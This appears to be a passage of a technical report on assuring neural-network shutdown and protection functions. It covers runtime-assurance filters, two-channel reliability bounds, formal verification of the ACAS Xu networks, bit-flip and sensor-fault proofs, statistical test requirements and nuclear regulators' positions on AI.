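The aircraft would have three layers of protection. A runtime-assurance filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A second monitor would hand control to a human safety pilot if values such as speed or angle of attack went outside set limits. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

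The filter changes the network's command instead of replacing the network. It chooses the permitted command closest to the one the network wanted, and tightens the limits as danger approaches. If T is the temperature in the example plant, such a filter might require

rate of temperature rise ≤ 0.1 × (190 − T) per second.

This rule has no effect below 170 °C, because the heater cannot exceed 2 °C per second anyway. It limits the rise to 1 °C per second at 180 °C and to zero at 190 °C. This is smoother than a sudden trip, but the filter needs a good model of how power affects temperature. If the filter works through the heater's normal power regulator, it also cannot help when the regulator sticks at full power.

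The three layers of the proposed aircraft are not fully independent. The network, the filter, the second monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports, so a false report could mislead all of them. The pilot also has the view from the cockpit. The test would take place only in daylight and clear weather, and the pilot should be able to see the other aircraft throughout.

All commands also pass through one control selector, which chooses between the filtered network and the pilot. In the published diagram, the pilot's request to take over reaches the selector through the second monitor. If the selector stuck in the network's position, neither the second monitor nor the pilot could take control. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to report its own faults, so that the selector switches to the pilot automatically. This covers faults that the filter detects, but not a filter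 that passes a dangerous command as safe.

The analysis also found that the network should not be switched on until a check confirms that the aircraft is far enough from the boundary and from the other aircraft for the filter to prevent a violation. In Simplex terms, the aircraft must start inside the recoverable region. The work produced a useful list of requirements, but it contains no flight data and cannot show how well the protection would perform.

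### A complex channel and a simple one

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its probability of failing on demand must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to assess such a pair without assuming that the two systems fail independently.

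The complex channel, A, fails on a random demand with probability p_A. The simple channel, B, is either perfect, meaning that no design error will ever make it fail, or imperfect. The probability that it is imperfect is p_B.

If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail through a design error. If A works on a demand, the pair works too. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

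P(pair fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying two failure rates is normally a mistake, because a demand that is hard for one channel may also be hard for the other. Here, only p_A is a failure rate. The other factor is the probability that B contains a design error, and whether B contains one does not depend on the next demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B has an error somewhere does not change the chance that A will fail on that demand.

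Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect. Then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

This figure averages over the engineers' uncertainty about B. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails through a design error, and a 1% chance that the pair fails as often as 1 in 1,000. If a company installs the same pair in 50 plants, B will probably be perfect in all of them or imperfect in all of them.

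The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the plant to a safe state alone, and the two share almost no equipment.
- The tests that establish p_A contain the same mix of demands as real operation and judge every result correctly.
- "Perfect" refers to the actual safety need and covers the whole design. A trip that exactly follows a specification of 280 °C, when the vessel needs 180 °C, is imperfect.
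- Engineers account for random hardware failures separately.
- Doubts about one channel do not imply doubts about the other, except through shared causes.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared causes, such as misunderstood safety requirements, by adding a probability C:

P(pair fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the result in the example to 2 in 100,000. Making channel A ten times more reliable would then only reduce the total to 1.1 in 100,000.

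Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind for channel A, but their calculation uses nothing about A except its failure probability. A learned trip could therefore be channel A, with the plain temperature comparison as channel B. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the network fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The two networks in the last section also failed once in 1,000 demands each, and both failed on the same demand once in 10,000. Replacing one of them with a simple comparison gives a bound on joint failure that is one-fifth of that rate, even with the allowance for shared causes.

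p_B is the weak point because no one can measure it by counting failures. Engineers have to judge it from proofs, reviews and tests, and a single design failure in testing disproves perfection. A value of 1 in 100 seems reasonable for a backup that only makes a comparison with one fixed temperature, but it would be much harder to defend for one that had to steer a car. Later work, including *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, examines a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

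### Aircraft have no off switch

The main objection to this approach is that many systems have no safe stopped state. The example plant has one, but an aircraft in flight needs a working controller until it lands.

An aircraft's backup must therefore work for much longer than a protective trip does. If the backup fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails before the aircraft lands is about 1 in 120,000 when landing is five minutes away and 1 in 2,000 when it is five hours away. Losing the backup during that time would be catastrophic, so it needs redundancy of its own.

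The designers then have to install a conventional control system that can fly and land the aircraft despite a single failure. The network can improve performance but can't replace that system, which weakens the commercial case for the network but not the safety case. Because runtime assurance relies on this conventional system, it cannot help with a task that no conventional controller can do.

Unnecessary takeovers are also more serious in the air than in the example plant, where a false trip reduces production. A sudden manoeuvre close to another aircraft could cause a collision. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such unwanted actions because these become more likely when two channels can each intervene.

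Automatic ground-collision avoidance is the best-known example of this kind of protection in service. The US Air Force has used the Auto GCAS system on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has not done so in time. The pilot then resumes control. Hobbs and colleagues report a design requirement that a recovery must not harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. Nagarajan and colleagues list the system among the worked examples in F3269.

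Auto GCAS shows that a backup can take over in flight and then return control, even though an aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state. But it backs up a trained human pilot, who seldom flies towards the ground by mistake. A neural network might need the backup more often and in stranger situations. Someone or something must also fly the aircraft after the recovery. In the formation test, the safety pilot does this, but the 737 MAX accidents showed that it is risky to assume pilots will always respond as planned.

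### A stopped car can still be in danger

Stopping is not always safe for a car. If it stops in the fast lane of a motorway, it may avoid an obstacle ahead but be hit from behind.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested runtime assurance for automated driving in simulation. A learned system drove the car using cameras and lidar. A separate safety layer used lidar and a simple geometric method guaranteed to detect obstacles above a minimum height, which depends on their distance. The guarantee holds only at speeds at which the car can still stop in time. If the learned system missed an obstacle, the safety layer braked.

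The older version of this design treats every nearby obstacle as a threat. The new version also uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The researchers made the learned system ignore a parked obstacle and ran each test ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that completed the route |
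|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with learned lane boundaries | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and the new one stopped the car needlessly much less often. But when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car never completed the route with either layer, because it stopped and the test ended. In a separate experiment, the safety layer sent the missed obstacle's position to the route planner so the car could try to steer around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

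The improvement depends on the learned lane boundaries being correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that using them does not weaken the guarantee, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's results, and a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They acknowledge that the new version is riskier than the old one if both detectors fail together, but call the increase marginal. Its size depends on the probabilities. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time by itself, a missed obstacle always does unless the safety layer brakes, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is then 20% with the older design and

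0.2 + 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 60%

with the new one. Both detectors are also part of the same neural network and use the same sensors, so low sun or a corrupted weight could easily affect both.

The guarantee is also narrower than a single-failure requirement. It assumes that all sensors and the brakes work, and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. An analyst checking for single failures would consider a failed lidar, which would disable the safety layer and leave the learned system with only its cameras.

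A better backup would pull the car over to the side of the road instead of stopping it in its lane. To do that, it would have to find the edge of the road, predict the movements of other cars and choose a gap. Designers turned to neural networks for these very tasks, so such a backup would be much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

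## What proof and testing can show about a learned shutdown function

If a car's backup also needs a neural network, the safety argument has to rely on that network. This is the component reading, and it also applies when a network replaces the example plant's check of temperature against 180 °C. Designers might want a learned trip because some kinds of overheating show up in the pattern of several measurements before any single measurement reaches its limit.

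### Four premises

A demonstration that such a network still acts in time after any one fault rests on four premises:

1. The fault model includes every fault that could matter.
2. A specification defines when the network must act.
3. A proof covers the network, the plant and the timing together.
4. The system in the plant is the same as the one the engineers analysed.

No one can prove that a list of faults is complete, but engineers can get close to a complete list by assuming broad classes of fault. The assumption that one sensor may show any value at any time covers a sensor that sticks, drifts or repeats old data. The assumption that one computer may give any output covers every fault inside a single computer, and three computers with 2-out-of-3 voting can tolerate such a fault. Identical copies of a network normally give no protection against training errors, but a proof that the network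 contains no dangerous errors would apply to every copy, leaving redundancy to deal with broken hardware.

A specification is harder to supply. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that engineers usually define a network's job by a set of examples, which doesn't cover the cases in between. Designers who can state exactly when to trip could often program that rule directly, though a network still makes sense if the rule is slow to compute. For the heater, the rule might be "trip if waiting another second would let the vessel pass 200 °C". A detailed simulation might be too slow to check this, but a network could approximate the answer quickly. The designers can also define states where the network must trip and states where it must not, and accept either answer in between. They have no such rule for camera images, because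 nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

### How verification works

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a region, including untested ones. Most tools work best on networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a toy trip network with one input, the temperature T, and two units:

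a = ReLU(T − 172)
b = ReLU(T − 182)
score = a − b

The network trips when the score is at least 8. The engineers want to prove that it trips at every temperature from 180 °C to 220 °C.

A constraint solver searches for a violation, meaning a temperature in that range with a score below 8. Up to 182 °C, the second unit gives zero, so the score is T − 172, which is at least 8 in that range. Above 182 °C, the score is (T − 172) − (T − 182) = 10. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds.

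Bound propagation avoids splitting the problem into cases. The simplest version passes ranges through the network. Here a is between 8 and 48 and b is between 0 and 38, so the score must be between −30 and 48. That is true but useless, because it ignores the fact that a and b rise together. A better version bounds each unit by straight lines. Between 180 °C and 220 °C, b never exceeds 0.95(T − 180), so

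score ≥ (T − 172) − 0.95(T − 180) = 0.05T − 1,

which is at least 8 throughout the range. This proves the property in one step.

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every possible output. Engineers can feed that set into a model of the plant, feed the resulting states back into the network, and repeat this for as many time steps as they need.

Constraint solving gives exact answers, but each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Bound propagation is fast but can fail to prove a property that is true. The best current tools calculate bounds first and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

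### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

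Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out errors between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used a new constraint solver to check ten properties of the networks. One property was that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Checking 171 combinations of network and property took about ten days of computing.

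| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Property proved | 130 |
| Violation found | 36 |
| No answer in the time allowed | 5 |

Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned one property, which the researchers later learned was too strict; the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The other was a real error in which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Most of the violations therefore came from the specification, even though ACAS Xu had a complete table to compare the networks with, which few learned components have.

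### From advice to collisions

All of these properties concern a single piece of advice. A safety argument has to show that the aircraft do not collide, which depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found encounters that ended in a collision, despite dozens of proofs about separate outputs.

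Clavière and colleagues used reachability analysis on the same problem. They divided the possible starting positions and headings of the intruder into 198,764 small boxes. For each box, their program:

1. calculated everywhere the two aircraft could be during the next second;
2. calculated all the advice the network could give for any of the resulting states;
3. repeated this for each possible piece of advice, for up to 20 seconds or until the intruder had left sensor range;
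4. checked whether the aircraft could ever come within 500 feet of each other.

If a box failed the check, the program divided it into smaller boxes and tried again. After about 12 days, it had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. Some of the rest may also be safe, because the calculated sets are larger than the real ones. The proof assumes that both aircraft stay at one altitude and fixed speeds, that the intruder flies straight, and that the aircraft starts each turn instantly. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller in the starting states not proved safe, which is a form of runtime assurance.

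Timing matters in the example plant too. With the powerful heater and a half-full vessel, the temperature can rise by 4 °C per second, and with the plain trip at 180 °C it peaks at exactly 200 °C, the vessel's limit. Suppose the network reads the sensors once a second and takes up to another second to answer. That delay can add up to 8 °C, so the vessel can overheat even if all the network's answers are correct.

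### What size of network the tools can handle

The tools have improved greatly since 2017. In the contest reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), 13 tools tried to settle questions about networks, either by proving a property or by finding a violation. The ten ACAS Xu properties gave 186 questions, each with a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47.

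| What the networks do | Inputs | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the safety of small control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Give collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Generate road images and judge them | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95% |
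| Classify small images (CORA set) | 784–3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Classify small images (CIFAR-100 set) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

The best tools settled almost every question about image generators that had only five inputs but up to 68 million parameters, so a network's size is not the only thing that determines whether they can settle a question about it. The questions also differ in how much they cover. A typical question about an image classifier is whether tiny changes to one picture can alter the answer, so a proof applies only to that picture and slightly changed versions of it.

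The control tasks are the closest to a shutdown function. Each network in that set combines the safety certificate with the controller and a model of the plant. The tools were used to determine whether every state that the network certifies is safe and leads only to other certified states. This property defines the recoverable region in a Simplex design. Three tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six violations. This satisfies the third premise for small systems if the plant model is accurate.

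The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a violation or they already know the right answer, so a clean record is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct. The organisers' long-term aim is to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would suit a shutdown function much better than trusting the tool.

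Rounding can also make the installed network behave differently from the analysed one. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. At 180 °C, the toy network's score is exactly 8, so even a tiny rounding error could stop it from tripping. The designers could lower the threshold to 7.9 to leave a margin. They must also analyse the final version of the network. If they convert its weights to 8-bit numbers to fit a cheaper chip, they have a slightly different network and need a new proof.

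### Proof with a corrupted weight

These proofs assume the weights are stored correctly. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 parameters, and at 32 bits each that makes about 426,000 possible single-bit faults. If a tool needs 10 seconds to check one property under each fault, checking them all would take about 49 days on one machine, or about six years for all 45 networks. Using more machines would shorten the time, but some of the checks would still fail, because flipping a single bit can make a small weight enormous.

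In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a faster method for networks that store their weights as small integers. Storing weights this way limits the damage from a flipped bit. Their tool replaces a parameter with ranges that contain every value a fault could give it, then calculates bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose, it uses an exact solver. They took retrained 8-bit versions of the ACAS Xu networks and chose 55 pairs of network and property for which the property held without faults. For each pair, they allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in any one parameter, which gave 165 tasks.

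| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Property holds whichever parameter is corrupted | 14 |
| At least one corrupted parameter breaks the property | 133 |
| No answer within an hour | 18 |

Depending on the property, the bounds alone cleared between 98% and 99.9% of the parameters, leaving roughly 13 to 270 in each network that might be dangerous. A single-failure analysis has to consider every one. Larger networks that read handwritten digits did better. With 8-bit weights and one flipped bit, the tool proved all 40 tasks for two networks of about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, but each task concerned one exact image. Zhang and colleagues left 32-bit networks for future work and expect that an attacker could almost always break them.

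Designers therefore use hardware to exclude these faults instead of trying to prove that the network tolerates them. In addition to using error-correcting memory, the computer can verify a checksum of all the weights before each decision and signal a trip if the checksum is wrong. This is practical because the parameters of one ACAS Xu network fill only about 53 kilobytes. Engineers then have to show only that the channel trips if the weights are corrupted, and they don't have to analyze how the corrupted network would behave. The checking circuit can also fail silently, so technicians must test it regularly by deliberately loading a wrong value.

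A checksum of the weights does not detect faults in the intermediate values of a calculation, which *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) treats as a separate kind of fault from those in the weights. Designers therefore still need voting between separate computers.

Designers of larger networks may want to protect only some of the weights. *SANAI* (2026), which hides error-correcting data inside a network's own weights, found that the damage in one image classifier was concentrated in the top 1% of weights. Protecting the layers that held them, about a quarter of the network, was enough, and covering the next 8% brought no benefit. But that experiment measured average accuracy, and one unprotected weight could still defeat a shutdown function in some rare state. Zhang and colleagues' method is a better guide for a safety function, because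 designers could protect every parameter it fails to clear.

### Proof with a broken sensor

A broken sensor is easier to include in a proof because its reading is one of the network's inputs. Suppose the trip network reads three temperature sensors. Engineers can use a tool to prove that the network trips whenever two of them show at least 180 °C, whatever the third one shows. This takes three proofs, one for each sensor that might be faulty.

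A network that had learned to average the readings would fail this check, because one sensor stuck at 140 °C would pull the average down to 170 °C when the others read 185 °C. A network that had learned to use the middle reading would pass, and ReLU units can calculate that reading exactly, because the larger of x and y is x + ReLU(y − x) and a similar formula gives the smaller.

Katz and colleagues proved a weaker result about small errors in all the inputs at once, using one ACAS Xu network and five encounters. In three encounters, no error of up to 0.1, on the scale of the network's inputs, could change the advice. In the other two, an error of 0.05 could change it but one of 0.025 could not. This kind of result covers ordinary sensor inaccuracy but not a stuck sensor.

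A proof cannot make up for missing sensor data. If only the flow meter reveals a blocked pipe, no network can detect the blockage after the flow meter sticks. A verification tool would report a violation, and the designers would have to install a second flow meter.

### Counting failure-free demands

Testing can cover the sensors, computers, network and valves all at once, and it requires no access to the weights. If a trip fails on each demand with probability p, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p, engineers need enough failure-free tests to bring that figure down to 5%:

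n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The table assumes that each test of an on-demand trip takes ten minutes.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at most once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 3 weeks |
| Fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 7 months |
| Fails at most once in a million demands | 3 million demands | 57 years |
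| Fails at most once in a billion hours of continuous operation | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

Testing is practical for the first two rows, which match the target for Sizewell B's primary protection system and the limit for SIL 4. If one test fails, the engineers need about 47,000 tests in total to support the 1 in 10,000 claim. If they then correct the error, they have a new network and must start testing again.

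The last row is the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot confirm such a figure, since even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years. They also rejected extrapolating from the falling rate of errors during development, which does not reach such extreme values, and multiplying the failure rates of several programs, which assumes an independence that would itself take too long to confirm. The argument does not depend on how developers made the software, so it applies equally to a trained network.

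A thousand computers, each running a simulator a thousand times faster than the plant, could simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. The claim would then depend on the simulator, whose errors would also have to matter less than once in a billion hours. Checking that against the real plant would run into the same limit.

Even modest claims require tests with the same mix of emergencies as the plant. Suppose the network always fails after a cold refill. If refills cause 1 in 1,000 real emergencies but only 1 in 100,000 simulated ones, the network has about a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. If it passed, the engineers would claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but the real probability would be ten times higher.

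### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a probability and update it with the test results. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers know almost nothing at the start and then see t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is about

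t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing. Engineers who start with stronger initial beliefs about its reliability will get a better figure, but that figure will come mostly from those beliefs. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing, they must have expected 999,000 hours before they began.

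Conservative Bayesian methods, which these researchers and their colleagues developed later, need only a limited initial belief. Suppose the engineers are willing to say that there is a probability θ that the network contains no dangerous error at all. They say nothing about how bad it is otherwise. The method then assumes the worst distribution that fits this belief, which gives most weight to a failure probability of about 1/n, because an error that rare could easily escape n tests. After n failure-free demands, the probability of failure on the next one is at most about

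(1 − θ) / (θ × 2.718 × n).

| Initial probability of no dangerous error | Highest chance of failure on the next demand, after 10,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37 in a million |
| 90% | 4 in a million |
| 99% | 0.4 in a million |

Proof and testing can support each other here. A proof that the network trips in every state where it must is good reason to believe it has no dangerous error. The remaining doubt is about the specification, the plant model and the verification tool, and realistic tests can expose mistakes in all three. But θ is judged rather than measured, as with Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel. A regulator who accepts a θ of 50% instead of 90% gets a limit nine times as high from the same tests.

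### Retraining and changed conditions

Test evidence applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Retraining changes most of the weights, usually by small amounts, and engineers cannot assume that the new version is at least as good in every emergency. The old tests may suggest that it probably is, but they don't support the same reliability figure. Engineers can often show that a small change to a conventional program doesn't affect the rest of it, but this is much harder to show for a network because all its weights contribute to every answer.

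Each new version of the network also needs fresh tests that played no part in training or choosing it. Suppose a team trains 100 versions, each of which fails in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and runs 3,000 tests on each. About five will pass every test by luck. If the team installs one of those and reports only its result, it will appear to have shown with 95% confidence that the network fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, but that result is almost no evidence for the claim.

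Proofs are faster to renew than tests. If the specification and the plant stay the same, a tool can check a new version of an ACAS Xu network against all ten properties in under 20 minutes, whereas 30,000 tests take months. A network that keeps learning while it runs would still need a new proof after every change to its weights, before it uses the new weights.

A change in the plant weakens the evidence even if the network stays the same. Suppose the owner starts using a new liquid, and 1% of future emergencies are of a kind that the tests did not include. If the network misses all of them, its failure probability could be about 1 in 100, however many tests it has passed. The proof also no longer applies if the new liquid heats up faster than the plant model allows. Engineers can reduce this risk by stating the conditions that the evidence covers and having a separate simple device trip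 the heater when the plant is outside those conditions.

### What could meet the demand now

With current tools, a shutdown network could probably meet all four premises if it has about six inputs or fewer and up to a few thousand parameters, and if the plant is simple enough to model accurately. The network should read physical quantities such as temperature and pressure, act only on demand, and bring the plant to a state where it can stay. The designers would also have to fix the weights, protect them in memory, and run the network on redundant computers with redundant sensors. Tools can check properties of much larger networks, but nobody has shown a complete proof that includes the plant and timing for such a network in a comparable shutdown function.

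| Learned function | Could a demonstration succeed now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tripping a heater from a few physical measurements | Probably, for targets down to about 1 in 10,000 demands | Errors in the specification or plant model |
| Collision advice from the ACAS Xu networks | Only for some encounters | Known collisions, and no complete proof for the rest |
| Emergency braking from camera images | No | No specification of what the images must contain |
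| Continuous flight control to 1 failure in a billion hours | Not by testing, and by proof only for very simple cases | Too little test time, and accurate models of the whole aircraft |
| Any of these with a network that learns in service | No, unless a tool checks every update first | The evidence expires with each change |

The heater's trip is the most favourable case, but also the one where designers least need a network. Comparing the temperature with 180 °C meets the same four premises with a far shorter argument. The network is worth crediting only as an addition to that comparison, for dangerous states the comparison would miss.

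## What regulators and standards allow learned components to do

A designer who can prove that a small shutdown network works still needs a regulator to accept the proof. Nuclear regulators have not written rules specifically for learned components, so they would judge one mostly by their existing rules for digital equipment. Regulators and standards bodies for aviation, cars and machinery have gone further, but few of their documents settle when designers may credit a learned component with a safety function.

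### What reactors use AI for today

Most of the AI tools that American nuclear plants have recently adopted search documents. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, launched an assistant called NIVA for the whole US fleet. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), it combines models trained on public NRC documents with the industry's operating records and repair procedures. A troubleshooting tool is in development. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that plants held a six-month trial before the launch.

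Almost all of the 94 American reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations in 2026, and most did, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, said in the same article that he did not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term.

Some tools deal more directly with the reactor core. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions an award for ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. A wrong forecast could mislead the people planning the reactor's operation, but the forecast does not move the control rods.

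Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that nuclear plants were using AI only for work unrelated to safety. But they also reported that the French supplier Framatome was developing a system to predict plant behaviour for operators, and that X-energy, an American reactor developer, was exploring fully autonomous control of its small gas-cooled reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's PROMETHEUS project also has autonomous reactor operation as a goal.

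A reactor can operate autonomously without its safety analysis crediting the AI. A learned controller could handle routine startups, power changes and shutdowns while a conventional protection system remained responsible for stopping the reactor in an emergency. This again treats the controller as part of the plant, with the network doing more of the operators' work.

### The joint paper of three nuclear regulators

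The most detailed regulatory statement on AI in nuclear plants is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and any of the three regulators may refuse a use of AI that another has accepted.

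The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts.

| | People can check the output first | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would matter little to safety | More freedom to use it | Operators need to maintain the AI so that its performance does not degrade |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | People need a robust way to check the output, for example when AI helps to design a safety system | The AI has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to limit the harm |

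A learned shutdown function belongs in the bottom right cell, where the regulators give "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" as a possible use.

The top row can be misleading. In the regulators' example, an AI system that only reads maintenance records recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often. An analyst who looked only for direct connections between the AI and the protection system would miss this effect.

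The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They therefore suggest that assurance may have to come from the surrounding architecture, such as conventional equipment that limits the AI's outputs or an independent system that can handle its failures. Diversity, redundancy and separation should still apply, so that safety never depends on a single layer. If the consequences of failure are very high, or conventional equipment could not intervene, the use of AI may be very hard to justify.

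Limiting outputs suits a controller better than a protective system. In the example plant, a fixed cap on the heater's power restricts what the network can do. But a network that controls when to trip has only two outputs, "trip" and "don't trip". "Don't trip" is correct nearly all the time but dangerous when a trip is needed, so an output limit can't rule it out. A learned trip therefore needs an independent way to stop the heating.

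The statement about failure probability is too sweeping for small networks. As the last section showed, about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, regardless of how the trip works internally. The regulators also write that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. This is a fair concern for a network that reads camera images, but less so for one with three temperature inputs. The regulators expect that better analysis methods may eventually justify relying on AI where failure would be serious.

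### What American rules would require

Muhlheim and colleagues conclude that AI performing a protection function must meet the requirements for a safety system. US regulations require such systems to comply with IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems that the joint paper describes as "based on single failure criterion". A learned trip function in a reactor licensed under Part 50 would therefore have to satisfy the single-failure criterion like any other trip function.

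A network would also have to follow the other design principles listed by Muhlheim and colleagues, including independence, diversity, predictable behaviour and simplicity. Identical copies of a network would not provide diversity, and a reviewer could reasonably ask why a network is simpler than comparing a temperature with 180 °C.

AI outside the protection system would get a lighter review. For AI that only advises operators, reviewers would look at whether its information is accurate and its uncertainty is clear. For AI that controls equipment, they would want more evidence as it takes over more decisions. Muhlheim and colleagues interpret Criterion 24, on separating control from protection, to mean that AI must not cause the protection system to fail.

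An incident with conventional software shows why the control system matters even when the protection system works. On 10 May 1996, staff at the Browns Ferry 2 reactor in Alabama saved new settings in the software that controlled the feedwater pumps. Nobody at the plant knew that saving them would restart part of the program. The restart set the demanded pump speed to zero for a few seconds, the water level fell, and the reactor shut down automatically. The protection system worked, but an ordinary software change had made it necessary, and loading new weights into a learned controller could do the same.

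The NRC has not announced a position on crediting AI since then. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* quoted Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, as saying that its rules were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". He was referring to a study by a contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, which had reviewed the regulations and more than 500 guides.

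The agency repeats that conclusion in Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, updated in November 2026, where it calls the framework "generally sufficient". (Since an executive order changed the US government's terminology, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies it used to call AI.)

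Even a sufficient regulatory framework can leave applicants without practical instructions. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the contractor found possible gaps in 71 guides. The contractor's recommendations included new guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design and fault detection in safety systems. The NRC's working group favoured writing guidance for particular uses and ranked new regulations among its least preferred options. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

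A new NRC strategy for AI is due within months, but the officials quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* mostly discussed how the agency's own staff would use AI.

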